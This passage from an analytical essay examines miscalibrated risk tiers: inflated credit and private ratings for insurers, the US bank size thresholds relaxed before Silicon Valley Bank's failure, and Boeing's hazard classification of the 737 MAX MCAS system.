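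Shopping of this kind can't explain most of the collapse, because only 6% of the tranches had a single rating and more than 80% had two or three. Issuers could still have influenced the agencies they hired by threatening to drop the stricter one. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* looked for that effect in collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securitisations whose pools often consist of tranches from earlier deals. It found that agencies raised their ratings above their models' results when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P also defaulted more often than those rated by only one, apparently the reverse of Benmelech and Dlugosz's result. The two findings may be compatible, because nearly all of Benmelech and Dlugosz's single-rated tranches came from ordinary mortgage deals and only 35 from CDOs.

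In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) measured a leading agency's adjustments by comparing the AAA tranches of 916 CDOs with the size that the agency's own model supported. In an earlier draft, they reported that the actual tranches were 12.1% larger on average. The adjustments were largest where the model gave the least favourable result, and the usual reasons for departing from a model didn't explain them. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later had the most severe downgrades. This is strong evidence that the agency's judgement made the ratings worse, though it doesn't show why analysts used it that way.

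The models themselves could also be wrong about how often borrowers default together, so an agency could rate every bond in a pool correctly and still be badly wrong about a tranche. Suppose a CDO holds ten bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and its top tranche loses money only if at least four default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 1.3%. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a housing crash, in which each bond has a 55% chance of default, and that otherwise the chance is 5%. Each bond still has a 10% chance of default overall, but the top tranche's chance of a loss rises to about 9%.

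CDOs built from mortgage securities were exposed to this error. On average, 70% of their assets were mortgage and home equity securities, 19% were other CDOs that also depended on housing, and about three-quarters dated from 2005 and 2006. As with banks' models, comparing the agencies' ratings would not have revealed a shared mistake. S&P and Fitch gave the same initial rating to 81% of the tranches they both rated.

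Honest error and ratings shopping can reinforce each other. S&P's model for CDOs backed by company debt assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated, and in 2005 analysts at Wachovia publicly called the assumption "outdated and implausible". Issuers could see which agency had the most lenient model and take their deals there. When S&P revised its method that December, it put tranches from 18 deals under review, and 14 of those deals had no rating from another agency.

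### Replacing ratings in the rules

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required American federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. For securitised bonds, banking regulators replaced ratings with a formula based on the capital required for the underlying loans and the tranche's place in the order of losses.

The ban doesn't cover the state officials who supervise American insurers. They coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) and still rely on ratings for most bonds, but in 2009 the NAIC began replacing ratings with its own modelling for mortgage securities. The new method used a model to estimate the expected loss on a security, then compared that loss with the security's value on the insurer's books.

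This took the decision away from agencies that issuers paid, but it introduced a different error. Suppose the model predicts that a security with a face value of 100 will repay 70, and the insurer already carries it at 70. The predicted further loss is zero, so the security gets the lowest capital charge. But it might repay only 50, and capital is supposed to cover that kind of unexpected loss.

The change was a case of miscalibration rather than gaming. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, found that it in effect abolished capital requirements for mortgage securities without government backing, saving insurers more than $18 billion of capital at the time. By 2015 these securities made up 40% of the high-yield assets in insurers' bond portfolios, mainly because insurers held on to old ones that agencies had downgraded. The paper's published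 version adds that insurers short of capital were especially likely to keep downgraded securities, and that insurers crowded other investors out of new issues.

### Finer tiers and private ratings

Until 2021 the NAIC sorted most other bonds into six tiers by rating. AAA and A− bonds were in the same tier, and insurers had to hold capital equal to 0.39% of the value of either, so they had a reason to buy the riskier one, much as banks did under Basel I. The NAIC then moved to 20 tiers, and the requirement is now 0.16% for a AAA bond and 1.02% for an A− bond.

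The finer scale makes riskier bonds more expensive to hold, but it also makes a generous rating more valuable. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that the life insurers whose requirements rose most under the new scale bought more bonds with private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the party that pays for them. These bonds grew from about 5% of life insurers' bond holdings at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024. Many are loans to companies that don't borrow on public markets.

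To test whether private ratings were inflated, the researchers compared bonds that the same company had issued in the same quarter. Those with private ratings had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower than those with public ratings. Among bonds with the same rating, the privately rated ones paid about 0.95 percentage points more interest. On paper, the most affected insurers had safer portfolios after the reform, but correcting for inflated ratings removed about half of the improvement. The reform explains only a small part of the market's growth. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that it added $33.3 billion of demand for private loans with private ratings, equal to about 8% of the privately rated bonds that life insurers held at the end of 2024.

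Higher interest is an imperfect sign of hidden default risk, because investors also demand it for bonds that are hard to sell. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, therefore compared actual defaults. Interest rates on privately rated bonds suggested that their ratings were about three steps too high, while default rates suggested about one step overall and about three for the safer grades. Privately rated investment-grade bonds defaulted at 0.43% a year, compared with 0.09% for publicly rated ones. These estimates rest on only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds of all grades, so a few more years of data could change them considerably.

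Among bonds that paid similar interest, the difference in defaults almost disappeared. Investors seem to have recognised the extra risk and demanded higher interest for it. The capital rules don't reflect that risk, because they treat a private rating exactly like a public one. A common proposal for removing the agencies' conflict of interest is to have investors pay for ratings, and some earlier research found that investor-paid ratings were more cautious. This works less well when the investor is an insurer that needs less capital if the rating is high.

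By 2025 life insurers held $478 billion of privately rated bonds. S&P Global (2026) reports that 94.7% of those they bought in the third quarter of 2025 had investment-grade ratings. That is reassuring only if the ratings are accurate, and Drexler and Polacek found the most rating inflation in the investment grades.

*Private Credit and Insurance Regulation* (2026) found that insurers with more private debt were not financially weaker than others, and that insurers which increased their holdings did not have a higher estimated risk of insolvency. This is a reason not to treat private loans as an emergency. But an insurer can hold some over-rated loans and remain solvent, so these findings provide little evidence about whether the ratings are accurate.

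### The comparison that regulators withdrew

The NAIC's Securities Valuation Office assesses bonds that lack an acceptable rating. In 2023 insurers obtained private ratings for 109 securities that the office had already assessed. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reported that about 97% of these ratings were higher than the office's assessments and that the average difference was 2.74 steps. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* gives averages of 3.01 steps for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. Small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80% of insurers' private ratings, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025).

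The 109 securities are not a representative sample of privately rated securities. The NAIC reviewed 3,879 filings with private ratings that year, and an insurer has little reason to pay for a second opinion unless it expects a better one. The average private rating may therefore be inflated by much less than 2.74 steps. The comparison is still unusually direct evidence of ratings shopping, because the regulator assessed the securities before the private raters did.

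The NAIC took the report down in May 2025. The NAIC (2025) said the report needed "further editorial work to clarify the analysis" and that people could misconstrue or misuse the information. Fitch had already cited the figures in a dispute between rating agencies, and a critic quoted by The DESK accused it of doing so to win business in private credit. The Royal Gazette reports that the NAIC acted after pushback from the industry and has published no update since. The NAIC identified no error in the figures in its withdrawal notice, but without a corrected report, outsiders can't check how the analysts chose and matched the securities.

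### The power to challenge a rating

In November 2024 the NAIC gave itself the power to set aside a rating that doesn't reasonably reflect an investment's risk. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026) describe the procedure in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*. An analyst or regulator flags a suspicious rating. If a committee of the valuation office agrees, it asks the insurers that hold the bond to supply information within 90 days. The office then makes its own assessment, and can proceed only if this differs from the official tier by at least three steps. A group of state regulators hears from the insurer, and from the rating agency if the insurer wishes, and votes on whether to remove the rating. If another agency has rated the bond, the insurer may be able to use that rating instead.

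These protections partly answer the industry's complaints. In 2023 six trade associations objected that the original proposal lacked an adequate appeals process, according to the Structured Finance Association's *SFA Signs Joint Trade Comment Letter on NAIC Designations* (2023). But the three-step test still allows a lot of inflation. A private rating inflated by one or two steps would pass, and Drexler and Polacek estimate overall inflation of one step. Sonnichsen and colleagues expect regulators to use the power very rarely, in "only the most egregious circumstances".

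The NAIC planned to start using the power in January 2026, but KBRA, an agency that issues many private ratings, noted in June that the start had been delayed. The NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026) recorded that the system was ready. The regulators still depend heavily on the agencies. According to the same minutes, some agencies stopped sending the NAIC their ratings after hackers got into its systems in June, and it had to suspend assigning rating-based tiers for weeks.

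The NAIC is also working on a way to assess whole agencies, since any agency that registers with the federal securities regulator can now qualify. KBRA argues that the NAIC should examine how an agency reaches its ratings and not push agencies towards the same answer, because independent opinions are useful to markets. That is a good argument against punishing an agency for being different, but it is weaker when the differences consistently favour the firm that needs the rating.

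Fitch wants the NAIC to judge each agency by the default rate of the bonds it rates, as European and British bank supervisors do, rather than by market prices or other agencies' ratings. Default records measure what ratings are meant to predict, but they accumulate slowly for safe bonds. Waiting for them would leave inflated ratings in use for years, while a bond's interest rate can indicate that its rating is inflated as soon as an insurer buys it.

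For collateralised loan obligations, which are CDOs made from company loans, the regulators are moving back towards ratings. The NAIC decided in 2023 to model these securities itself but repeatedly postponed the change. In 2026 its committees instead backed a proposal from the American Academy of Actuaries to keep using ratings with new capital charges. Insurers would have to hold extra capital against some tranches rated BBB− or lower if those tranches make up 4% or less of the deal. An agency that rates only the chance of default could give the same grade to two tranches that both start to lose money when the pool has lost 10%, even if one covers the next 2% of losses and the other the next 10%. A pool loss of 12% would wipe out the thin tranche but cost holders of the thick one only a fifth of their investment.

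## Bank size categories and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Risk weights and credit ratings help determine how much capital a bank needs for each loan or bond. American regulators also sort whole banks into tiers, mainly by total assets, and the largest banks face extra requirements. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), whose customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, failed after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Congress and the Federal Reserve had eased the requirements for banks of its size a few years earlier, and people still disagree about how much that contributed to the failure.

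### How the lines moved

Before the crisis of 2007–9, American banks of all sizes followed broadly the same safety rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a stricter regime for bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with more than $50 billion in assets. Its main requirements include stress tests that estimate a bank's losses in a severe downturn, plans for winding the bank down if it fails, and a minimum stock of assets that the bank can quickly turn into cash (Labonte, 2023, *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*).

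In 2018 Congress raised the general line to $250 billion. It freed banks between $50 billion and $100 billion from most of the regime and let the Fed decide which duties to apply between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed then sorted large banks into four categories in 2019:

| Category | Which banks |
|---|---|
| I | The eight American banks designated as important to the global financial system |
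| II | $700 billion or more in assets, or $75 billion or more in cross-border activity |
| III | $250 billion or more in assets, or $75 billion or more in nonbank assets, off-balance-sheet exposure or short-term wholesale funding |
| IV | Other banks with $100 billion or more in assets |

The $75 billion tests apply only to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Wholesale funding is money from large investors and institutions, which tend to withdraw it faster than households do. SVB was in Category IV, which had the least strict rules of the four categories.

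### What size leaves out

Regulators have good reasons to use size. A large bank's failure does more damage than a small one's, and supervisors can check total assets, which banks report every quarter, far more easily than an estimated probability of default. But size is a better guide to how much harm a failure would cause than to how likely it is.

Suppose two banks each have $150 billion in assets. One takes deposits from households, nearly all below the limit for federal deposit insurance, and makes short-term loans. The other takes deposits far above that limit from companies in a single industry and buys ten-year bonds. Both are in Category IV, but the second bank's depositors would lose money if it failed, so they have a reason to withdraw their deposits at the first sign of trouble.

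The bonds add to the danger. A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 if market interest rates rise to 4%. If such bonds make up 40% of a bank's assets, the bank loses about 8% of the value of its assets, which is as much as many banks' entire capital. The bank can hold the bonds until they repay in full, but only if depositors don't withdraw so much money that it has to sell them first.

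SVB was much more like the second bank. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, it had put a large share of its deposits into long-term bonds, and its assets had nearly doubled in 2021. The size threshold reflected that growth only when SVB eventually moved into Category IV. In American Banker's *Bowman details regulatory relief agenda for community banks*, the Fed's Michelle Bowman objects more generally that a fixed asset threshold ignores a bank's activities, business model and risk profile.

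The regime also depends on legal form, because it covers only banks with a holding company. Signature Bank and First Republic, which also failed in 2023, each had more than $100 billion in assets but were outside the regime because they had no holding company. Labonte notes that Zions Bank dropped its holding company in 2018, reportedly to leave the regime. This was regulatory arbitrage, but Zions did it openly, and a council of federal regulators approved the change after finding no significant risk that Zions could threaten financial stability.

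### Applying the old rules to SVB

In 2023 the Federal Reserve reviewed the failure and worked out how SVB would have fared if the rules had not changed. One of the main tests was the liquidity coverage ratio:

liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows expected over 30 days of stress.

A bank subject to the full requirement needs a ratio of at least 100%. SVB would have fallen short at every month-end from March 2022 to February 2023. Its ratio would have been 99.3% in March, 73.2% in September, about 91% in December and 82.6% at the end of February, less than two weeks before the bank failed. To comply, SVB would have needed about $8 billion more in liquid assets in December and $14 billion more in February.

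Under the 2019 rules, a Category IV bank had to meet a liquidity coverage requirement only if it had at least $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding. SVB reached that threshold in December 2022, but then had to meet only a reduced version, which counts 70% of the expected outflows. It would have passed this reduced test in every month the Fed examined. It would have failed the full test, which the Fed had removed for banks in its tier.

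The old rules would also have made SVB deduct some of its bond losses from its regulatory capital. Category IV banks could choose to leave these losses out. At the end of 2022, the bonds SVB classed as available for sale had cost $28.6 billion and were worth $26.1 billion. Counting that loss would have cut SVB's capital by $1.9 billion after tax and lowered its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%.

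That is a large drop, but 10.4% was well above the 7% that SVB needed, including its buffer. The old rule would have missed most of the problem because it didn't cover bonds that a bank says it will hold until they mature. SVB classified most of its bonds this way, so falls in their market value didn't reduce its capital. Banks largely decide for themselves how to classify their bonds, so this was another kind of self-classification, which the earlier rules also allowed.

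SVB would also have passed two of the other old tests, a minimum for stable funding over a year and a 3% leverage ratio. The liquidity result is therefore the strongest evidence that the old rules would have made a difference. But it was calculated for a bank that didn't have to meet the liquidity requirement. If SVB had been subject to it, it would probably have held more cash or fewer long-term bonds.

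The old rules might not have saved the bank. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023 alone, so an extra $14 billion of liquid assets would not have covered the run once it began. The rules might have helped more by requiring SVB to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter. A poor figure in 2022 could have forced the bank to raise money while it still had time, but could also have started the run sooner.

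The old liquidity requirement would have applied to SVB partly by luck. It covered banks with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion of foreign exposure on their balance sheets. SVB never met the asset test, but its foreign exposure had been above $10 billion since the second quarter of 2020. The foreign exposure test did not measure SVB's main weaknesses, which were its long-term bonds and deposits prone to sudden withdrawal.

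### Duties that arrived too late

Even the lighter duties of Category IV had not all taken effect when SVB failed. The rules gave a bank time to prepare after it crossed a line, and SVB grew faster than its new duties arrived. The Fed's review gives both sets of dates:

| Duty | Under the earlier rules | Under the rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2020 | 2024 |
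| Bank's own liquidity stress tests | Monthly | Quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full, before the failure | Reduced, from the fourth quarter of 2023 |

The Fed stress-tests Category IV banks only in even-numbered years. SVB was still in its transition period in 2022, so its first test was not due until 2024, and the bank collapsed before then.

The delays are a separate fault from setting the threshold too high, because SVB would have escaped some Category IV duties even if those duties had been perfectly chosen. Banks need time to hire staff and build reporting systems, and regulators average assets over four quarters so that a brief increase doesn't push a bank into a higher tier. But a fixed delay lets the fastest-growing banks become the largest before the duties apply. With a three-year delay, a bank that passes $100 billion and grows 10% a year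 has $133 billion in assets when the duty applies, while one that grows 60% a year has about $410 billion and has also passed the next threshold.

The old rules also gave banks time to comply, and in July 2018 the Fed gave SVB extra time to meet some of them. But that period began when a bank reached $50 billion in assets, so under the old rules SVB would have gone through three annual stress tests by the end of 2022. Those tests might not have exposed its main weakness, because the Fed's scenarios in those years centered on recessions with low interest rates. SVB would also have had to run its own tests with scenarios suited to its business, which might have included a sharp rise in rates.

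### The dispute over blame

The 2023 review, led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, concluded that the changes had "combined to create a weaker regulatory framework" for a firm like SVB. It said only that keeping the old rules "may have" led the bank to hold more capital and liquid assets.

Critics put more of the blame on SVB's managers and supervisors, and some of their best evidence comes from the same review. From the third quarter of 2022, SVB was already required to run its own liquidity stress tests and hold enough liquid assets to pass them over a 30-day period, but it didn't hold enough. No rule made it buy so many long-term bonds, and other banks in Category IV survived under the same rules.

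The case against the supervisors became stronger in September 2026, when Bowman announced the first findings of an independent review. The review found that the Fed's staff knew, or should have known, about SVB's main vulnerabilities (Times of Oman, *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 2026). *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports her saying that they had known at least nine months before the failure and had not acted appropriately. However, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) points out that the preliminary report mainly reassesses three earlier government reviews, so it relies on much the same evidence.

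Each account also fits the policy of the official behind it. Barr went on to propose higher capital requirements. Bowman wants to ease the rules and has cited the independent review as grounds for reorganising supervision. This is a reason to look at the evidence behind each conclusion, but it doesn't make either account wrong.

The two explanations are compatible, though how much weight each deserves is unclear. A supervisor who sees a weakness in a lightly regulated bank often has to persuade its managers to fix it. If the full liquidity requirement had applied, the supervisor could have cited a breach of a numerical minimum. But SVB's supervisors could already cite a failed internal test, so another failed test might not have made them act in time.

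According to the Fed's reconstruction, the problem was miscalibration, which the transition delays made worse. SVB was in the tier that the rules assigned, and nothing in the reconstruction suggests that it gamed its category.

### Staying below the line

The Fed's review concedes that, under the old rules, SVB might have managed its size and foreign exposure to avoid the heavier requirements. Cutting its foreign exposure to just under $10 billion would probably have been easier than shrinking the whole bank, and would have done little to make SVB safer.

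Banks say that crossing $100 billion in assets can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year in staff, systems and reporting, according to 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a Reuters report. If the cost is $50 million a year and a bank earns 1% a year on its assets, it needs another $5 billion of assets to cover the cost. A bank that expects to level off at $103 billion would therefore earn more by staying just under $100 billion, while one that expects to reach $130 billion would earn more by continuing to grow.

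If banks behave this way, they will bunch just below the line and leave a gap above it, and the width of the gap can be used to estimate the cost of crossing the line. At the $10 billion line, a gap that ended at $10.5 billion would imply a cost of about $5 million a year. This estimate has an advantage over banks' own figures because it is based on profit that banks actually give up by holding back growth, rather than on complaints they can make for free.

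However, the estimate would cover everything a bank loses by crossing the line, not just the cost of compliance. Banks above $10 billion also face a federal cap on their debit card fees. The 2018 law helps separate the two effects because it raised the line for banks' own mandatory stress tests from $10 billion to $250 billion but left the fee cap unchanged. If bunching at $10 billion shrank afterwards, the stress tests had probably caused some of it. The $50 billion line is harder to study because so few banks are near it that a gap could be due to chance.

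Mergers provide some less direct evidence that banks avoid crossing size thresholds. 证券时报 reports that banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks and savings institutions in ten years, and a lawyer quoted there expects higher thresholds to lead banks to pursue deals they have put off. But banks can also postpone mergers because of interest rates, share prices or doubts about regulatory approval, so the count alone doesn't show how much the thresholds matter.

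### Raising the lines with the economy

In January 2026 Bowman proposed adjusting the thresholds for growth in nominal GDP, which includes inflation and real economic growth. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates that this would raise them by 41.8%. The $100 billion threshold would become about $142 billion, and the $700 billion threshold about $993 billion. Five banks would leave Category III.

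The argument is that a fixed dollar threshold becomes stricter over time without anyone deciding that it should. A bank that had $80 billion in assets in 2019 and grew in step with the economy would now have about $113 billion, which would put it in Category IV although its share of the economy had not changed. Such a bank ends up in too high a tier, the reverse of the problem in most of the earlier cases. EconoTimes reported on 1 December that the Fed was still developing its proposal, which would adjust the fixed dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years.

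Indexing keeps a threshold at the same level relative to the economy, so it helps only if the threshold was set correctly at the start. The result depends heavily on the starting year. American nominal GDP has roughly doubled since 2010, so indexing the original $50 billion threshold would raise it to about $100 billion, where Category IV already starts. Indexing from 2019 would preserve the looser thresholds that the Fed's 2023 review criticised.

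The failures of 2023 also give some reason for caution about indexing the threshold, because a bank that it would exempt can still pose a wider danger. An indexed threshold of $142 billion would still have covered SVB, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, though from a later date. Signature had only about $110 billion and would have been exempt, yet its failure alongside SVB's led regulators to use emergency powers to protect the financial system.

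Higher thresholds would also give U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist more room to grow before reaching the top size threshold. Supporters say this would help these banks compete with the four biggest consumer banks, while critics of consolidation expect less competition and more systemic risk.

The Fed can't make all these changes alone. Only Congress can change the stress test requirement at $100 billion or the stricter standards above $250 billion, according to 证券时报. The Fed can change the requirements it added itself, including the capital planning and liquidity rules at $100 billion and the whole $700 billion tier. Senator Katie Britt has prepared a bill to index bank thresholds, according to *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026).

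The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, has gone much further than indexing. In December 2025 it proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. Bloomberg Law's *OCC's Bank Threshold Change Puts System at Risk, Critics Warn* (2026) reports that the agency wants to free smaller banks from requirements such as heavy board involvement in risk management. Inflation and growth can't explain a fourteenfold increase, so the proposal depends on the claim that banks below $700 billion don't need those standards.

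None of these increases would make the thresholds more useful for identifying a bank like SVB, because the thresholds would still be based mainly on size. After SVB failed, Barr proposed requiring regional banks to count unrealised gains and losses in their capital, which would have addressed one of SVB's weaknesses. The plan stalled amid opposition from the industry and politicians, according to WCBM's *Banking regulators propose loosening capital requirements for banks*.

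## Aircraft: the hazard class of the Boeing 737 MAX flight-control system

The manufacturer of a new aircraft has to predict how dangerous a failure would be, which often depends on how the pilots respond. Aviation regulators have no reported figure for this danger, whereas bank supervisors can check a bank's size in its quarterly reports.

Boeing predicted that pilots of its 737 MAX would quickly correct any fault in MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. It therefore put such a fault in a middle hazard class, and the software went into service relying on one sensor at a time. Two of the aircraft crashed after a sensor gave false readings: Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board died.

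### How aircraft makers classify failures

For each function of a system, the maker asks what would happen if it stopped working or worked when it shouldn't, then puts each failure into one of four classes. European rules and industry practice set a maximum probability for each class. The last column of the table applies these limits to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

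| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Frequency in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 times a year |
| Major | Less control, less redundancy or a heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 | 30 times a year |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope reliably, or a few people may be badly hurt | 1 in 10 million | About once in 3 years |
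| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | About once in 330 years |

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, took part in both crash inquiries. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that a failure's hazard class determines the safety requirements for equipment, crew procedures and training. A minor failure needs no numerical analysis, while a catastrophic one needs a detailed account of every combination of faults that could cause it.

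The hazard class also affects how many sensors a system needs. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. A system that relies on that sensor alone just meets the limit for a major failure, but exceeds the limit for a catastrophic one by a factor of 10,000. If the system acts only when two independent sensors agree, both must give false readings at the same time to trigger it wrongly. The chance of that in any hour is about 1 in 10 billion, which meets the catastrophic limit.

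When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, the American rule was coarser than the European one. Boeing (2022) compared the two in a safety analysis that the FAA later released. Both required catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", but only the European rule added that no single failure may cause one. A separate American rule did require an aircraft to survive any single failure in its flight controls without "exceptional piloting skill or strength", so relying on a single sensor could be acceptable if an ordinary pilot could deal with the consequences of its failure.

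### Company staff who act for the regulator

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve some documents and test results on its behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification. Most aviation authorities do something similar, because manufacturers employ many of the people with the necessary expertise.

*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) presents the findings of specialists from NASA and ten aviation authorities, including the FAA, whom the FAA asked after the crashes to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme. The FAA at first delegated about 40% of the project's certification plans and later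 delegated more. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too.

Boeing therefore came close to classifying the hazard itself, since it proposed the class and its employees approved much of the supporting work. The specialists did not object to delegation, provided the regulator stays closely involved. But they found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA, and believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

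The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, found that an employee with delegated authority had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about the effect of faulty sensor data on MCAS and the possibility that it would activate repeatedly. The employee didn't pass these concerns on to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design adequately.

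### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. Boeing found that the engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter the upward push. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

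The first version of MCAS was for unusual high-speed manoeuvres such as tight turns, and could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. Slower air pushes less on the stabiliser, which has to move further to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing classed the loss of MCAS as minor. It classed unintended activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme conditions that the aircraft would rarely meet.

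The hazardous class should have imposed a much stricter limit, but Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions. On that arithmetic, a system that only just met the limit for a major failure would get

1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 million,

which is ten times better than the hazardous class requires. The higher class therefore added no numerical requirement to the lower one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this was not standard practice, and that the FAA guidance containing the 1-in-1,000 figure meant it for choosing flight tests.

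### What Boeing reassessed after the change

Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator after the March 2016 change, and that the hazard classes stayed the same. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version of the software after the high-speed-only one. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it did not update the formal safety assessment when it extended the software to low speeds.

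Both accounts can be true, since a pilot can try out a failure in a simulator without anyone working through its causes on paper. But Boeing's test moved the stabiliser as MCAS would without simulating the false sensor reading behind the movement, so it left out the reading's other effects. On the accident flights, these included the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

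A separate Boeing analysis of combined failures also missed the problem. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it covered only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. Boeing already rated that case catastrophic, so it saw no need to revise the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis didn't cover a false reading from one sensor, which was much more likely and had much worse effects once MCAS was added.

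### The four-second assumption

MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second. FAA guidance for test flights often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognise a fault and three more to respond. Boeing used the same figures in its design, and in four seconds the stabiliser would move

4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome without trouble. With no response, the stabiliser would reach the new 2.5-degree limit in a little over nine seconds. Under the old limit it would have stopped after about two seconds at that rate, so a slow response would have made no difference to how far it moved.

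Boeing had evidence that some pilots would take longer than four seconds to respond. According to the House committee, which cites a Boeing document dated 30 March 2016, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing decided that same month to extend MCAS. The same fault could be classed as major if the pilot responded in four seconds and catastrophic if the response took more than ten. A design that depended on one sensor would have been very hard to justify in the catastrophic class.

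Boeing also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because it expected the crew to undo each movement completely. After a pilot used the electric trim switches to move the stabiliser back, MCAS would wait five seconds and push the nose down again if the sensor still showed a high angle. If a crew leaves 0.5 degrees uncorrected each time, five activations add up to 2.5 degrees, as much as one full activation with no response.

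On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they didn't fully reverse. The Ethiopian Airlines crew only partly reversed the first push. They switched off power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but the stabiliser was still out of position. They could then move it only with a hand-operated wheel, which gets harder to turn as speed rises. Flight data suggest that someone restored the power about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS activated again.

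### The case for Boeing's assumption

Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond quickly followed FAA guidance, which said that a pilot could be expected to take "immediate action" to relieve heavy forces on the controls. Boeing applied this assumption to all its models. According to Antara News' *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610*, the Indonesian investigators agreed that the assumptions, which turned out to be wrong, matched the accepted references. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the pilots faced the same fault, cut power to the stabiliser and landed safely. But they cut the power after the flight-control system had activated several times, and the House committee credits a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, with recognising the problem.

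The guidance was weak. It was based on pilots responding to a fault within four seconds, one to recognize it and three to react, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting that figure. The three-second reaction time dated from decades ago, when crews constantly watched the autopilot, and the guidance was meant for test pilots who know which fault is coming. A NASA study of working airline pilots found much longer response times, even for events they expected. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was under one second, so they could assume one second without showing that it was realistic.

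Following the guidance is therefore a good defence against the charge that Boeing made up a convenient number, but a weaker defence of the design. The FAA let manufacturers assume a correct pilot response partly on the condition that they designed controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. Boeing also instructed its own engineers to try to remove a hazard, or protect against it by design, before relying on the pilot. And once a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, the company had reason to question the assumption, whatever the guidance allowed.

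The hazard class was mainly a case of miscalibration, because the FAA's standard assumed that pilots would respond faster than they do in real emergencies. It also involved drift, because MCAS became more powerful while its hazard class stayed the same.

### Pilot training as a second tier

The FAA used a separate set of tiers for the training pilots need when they move between versions of an aircraft. Level A requires only reading, Level B adds instruction such as a computer course, Levels C and D require training devices, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. The FAA put the move from the previous 737 to the MAX at Level B.

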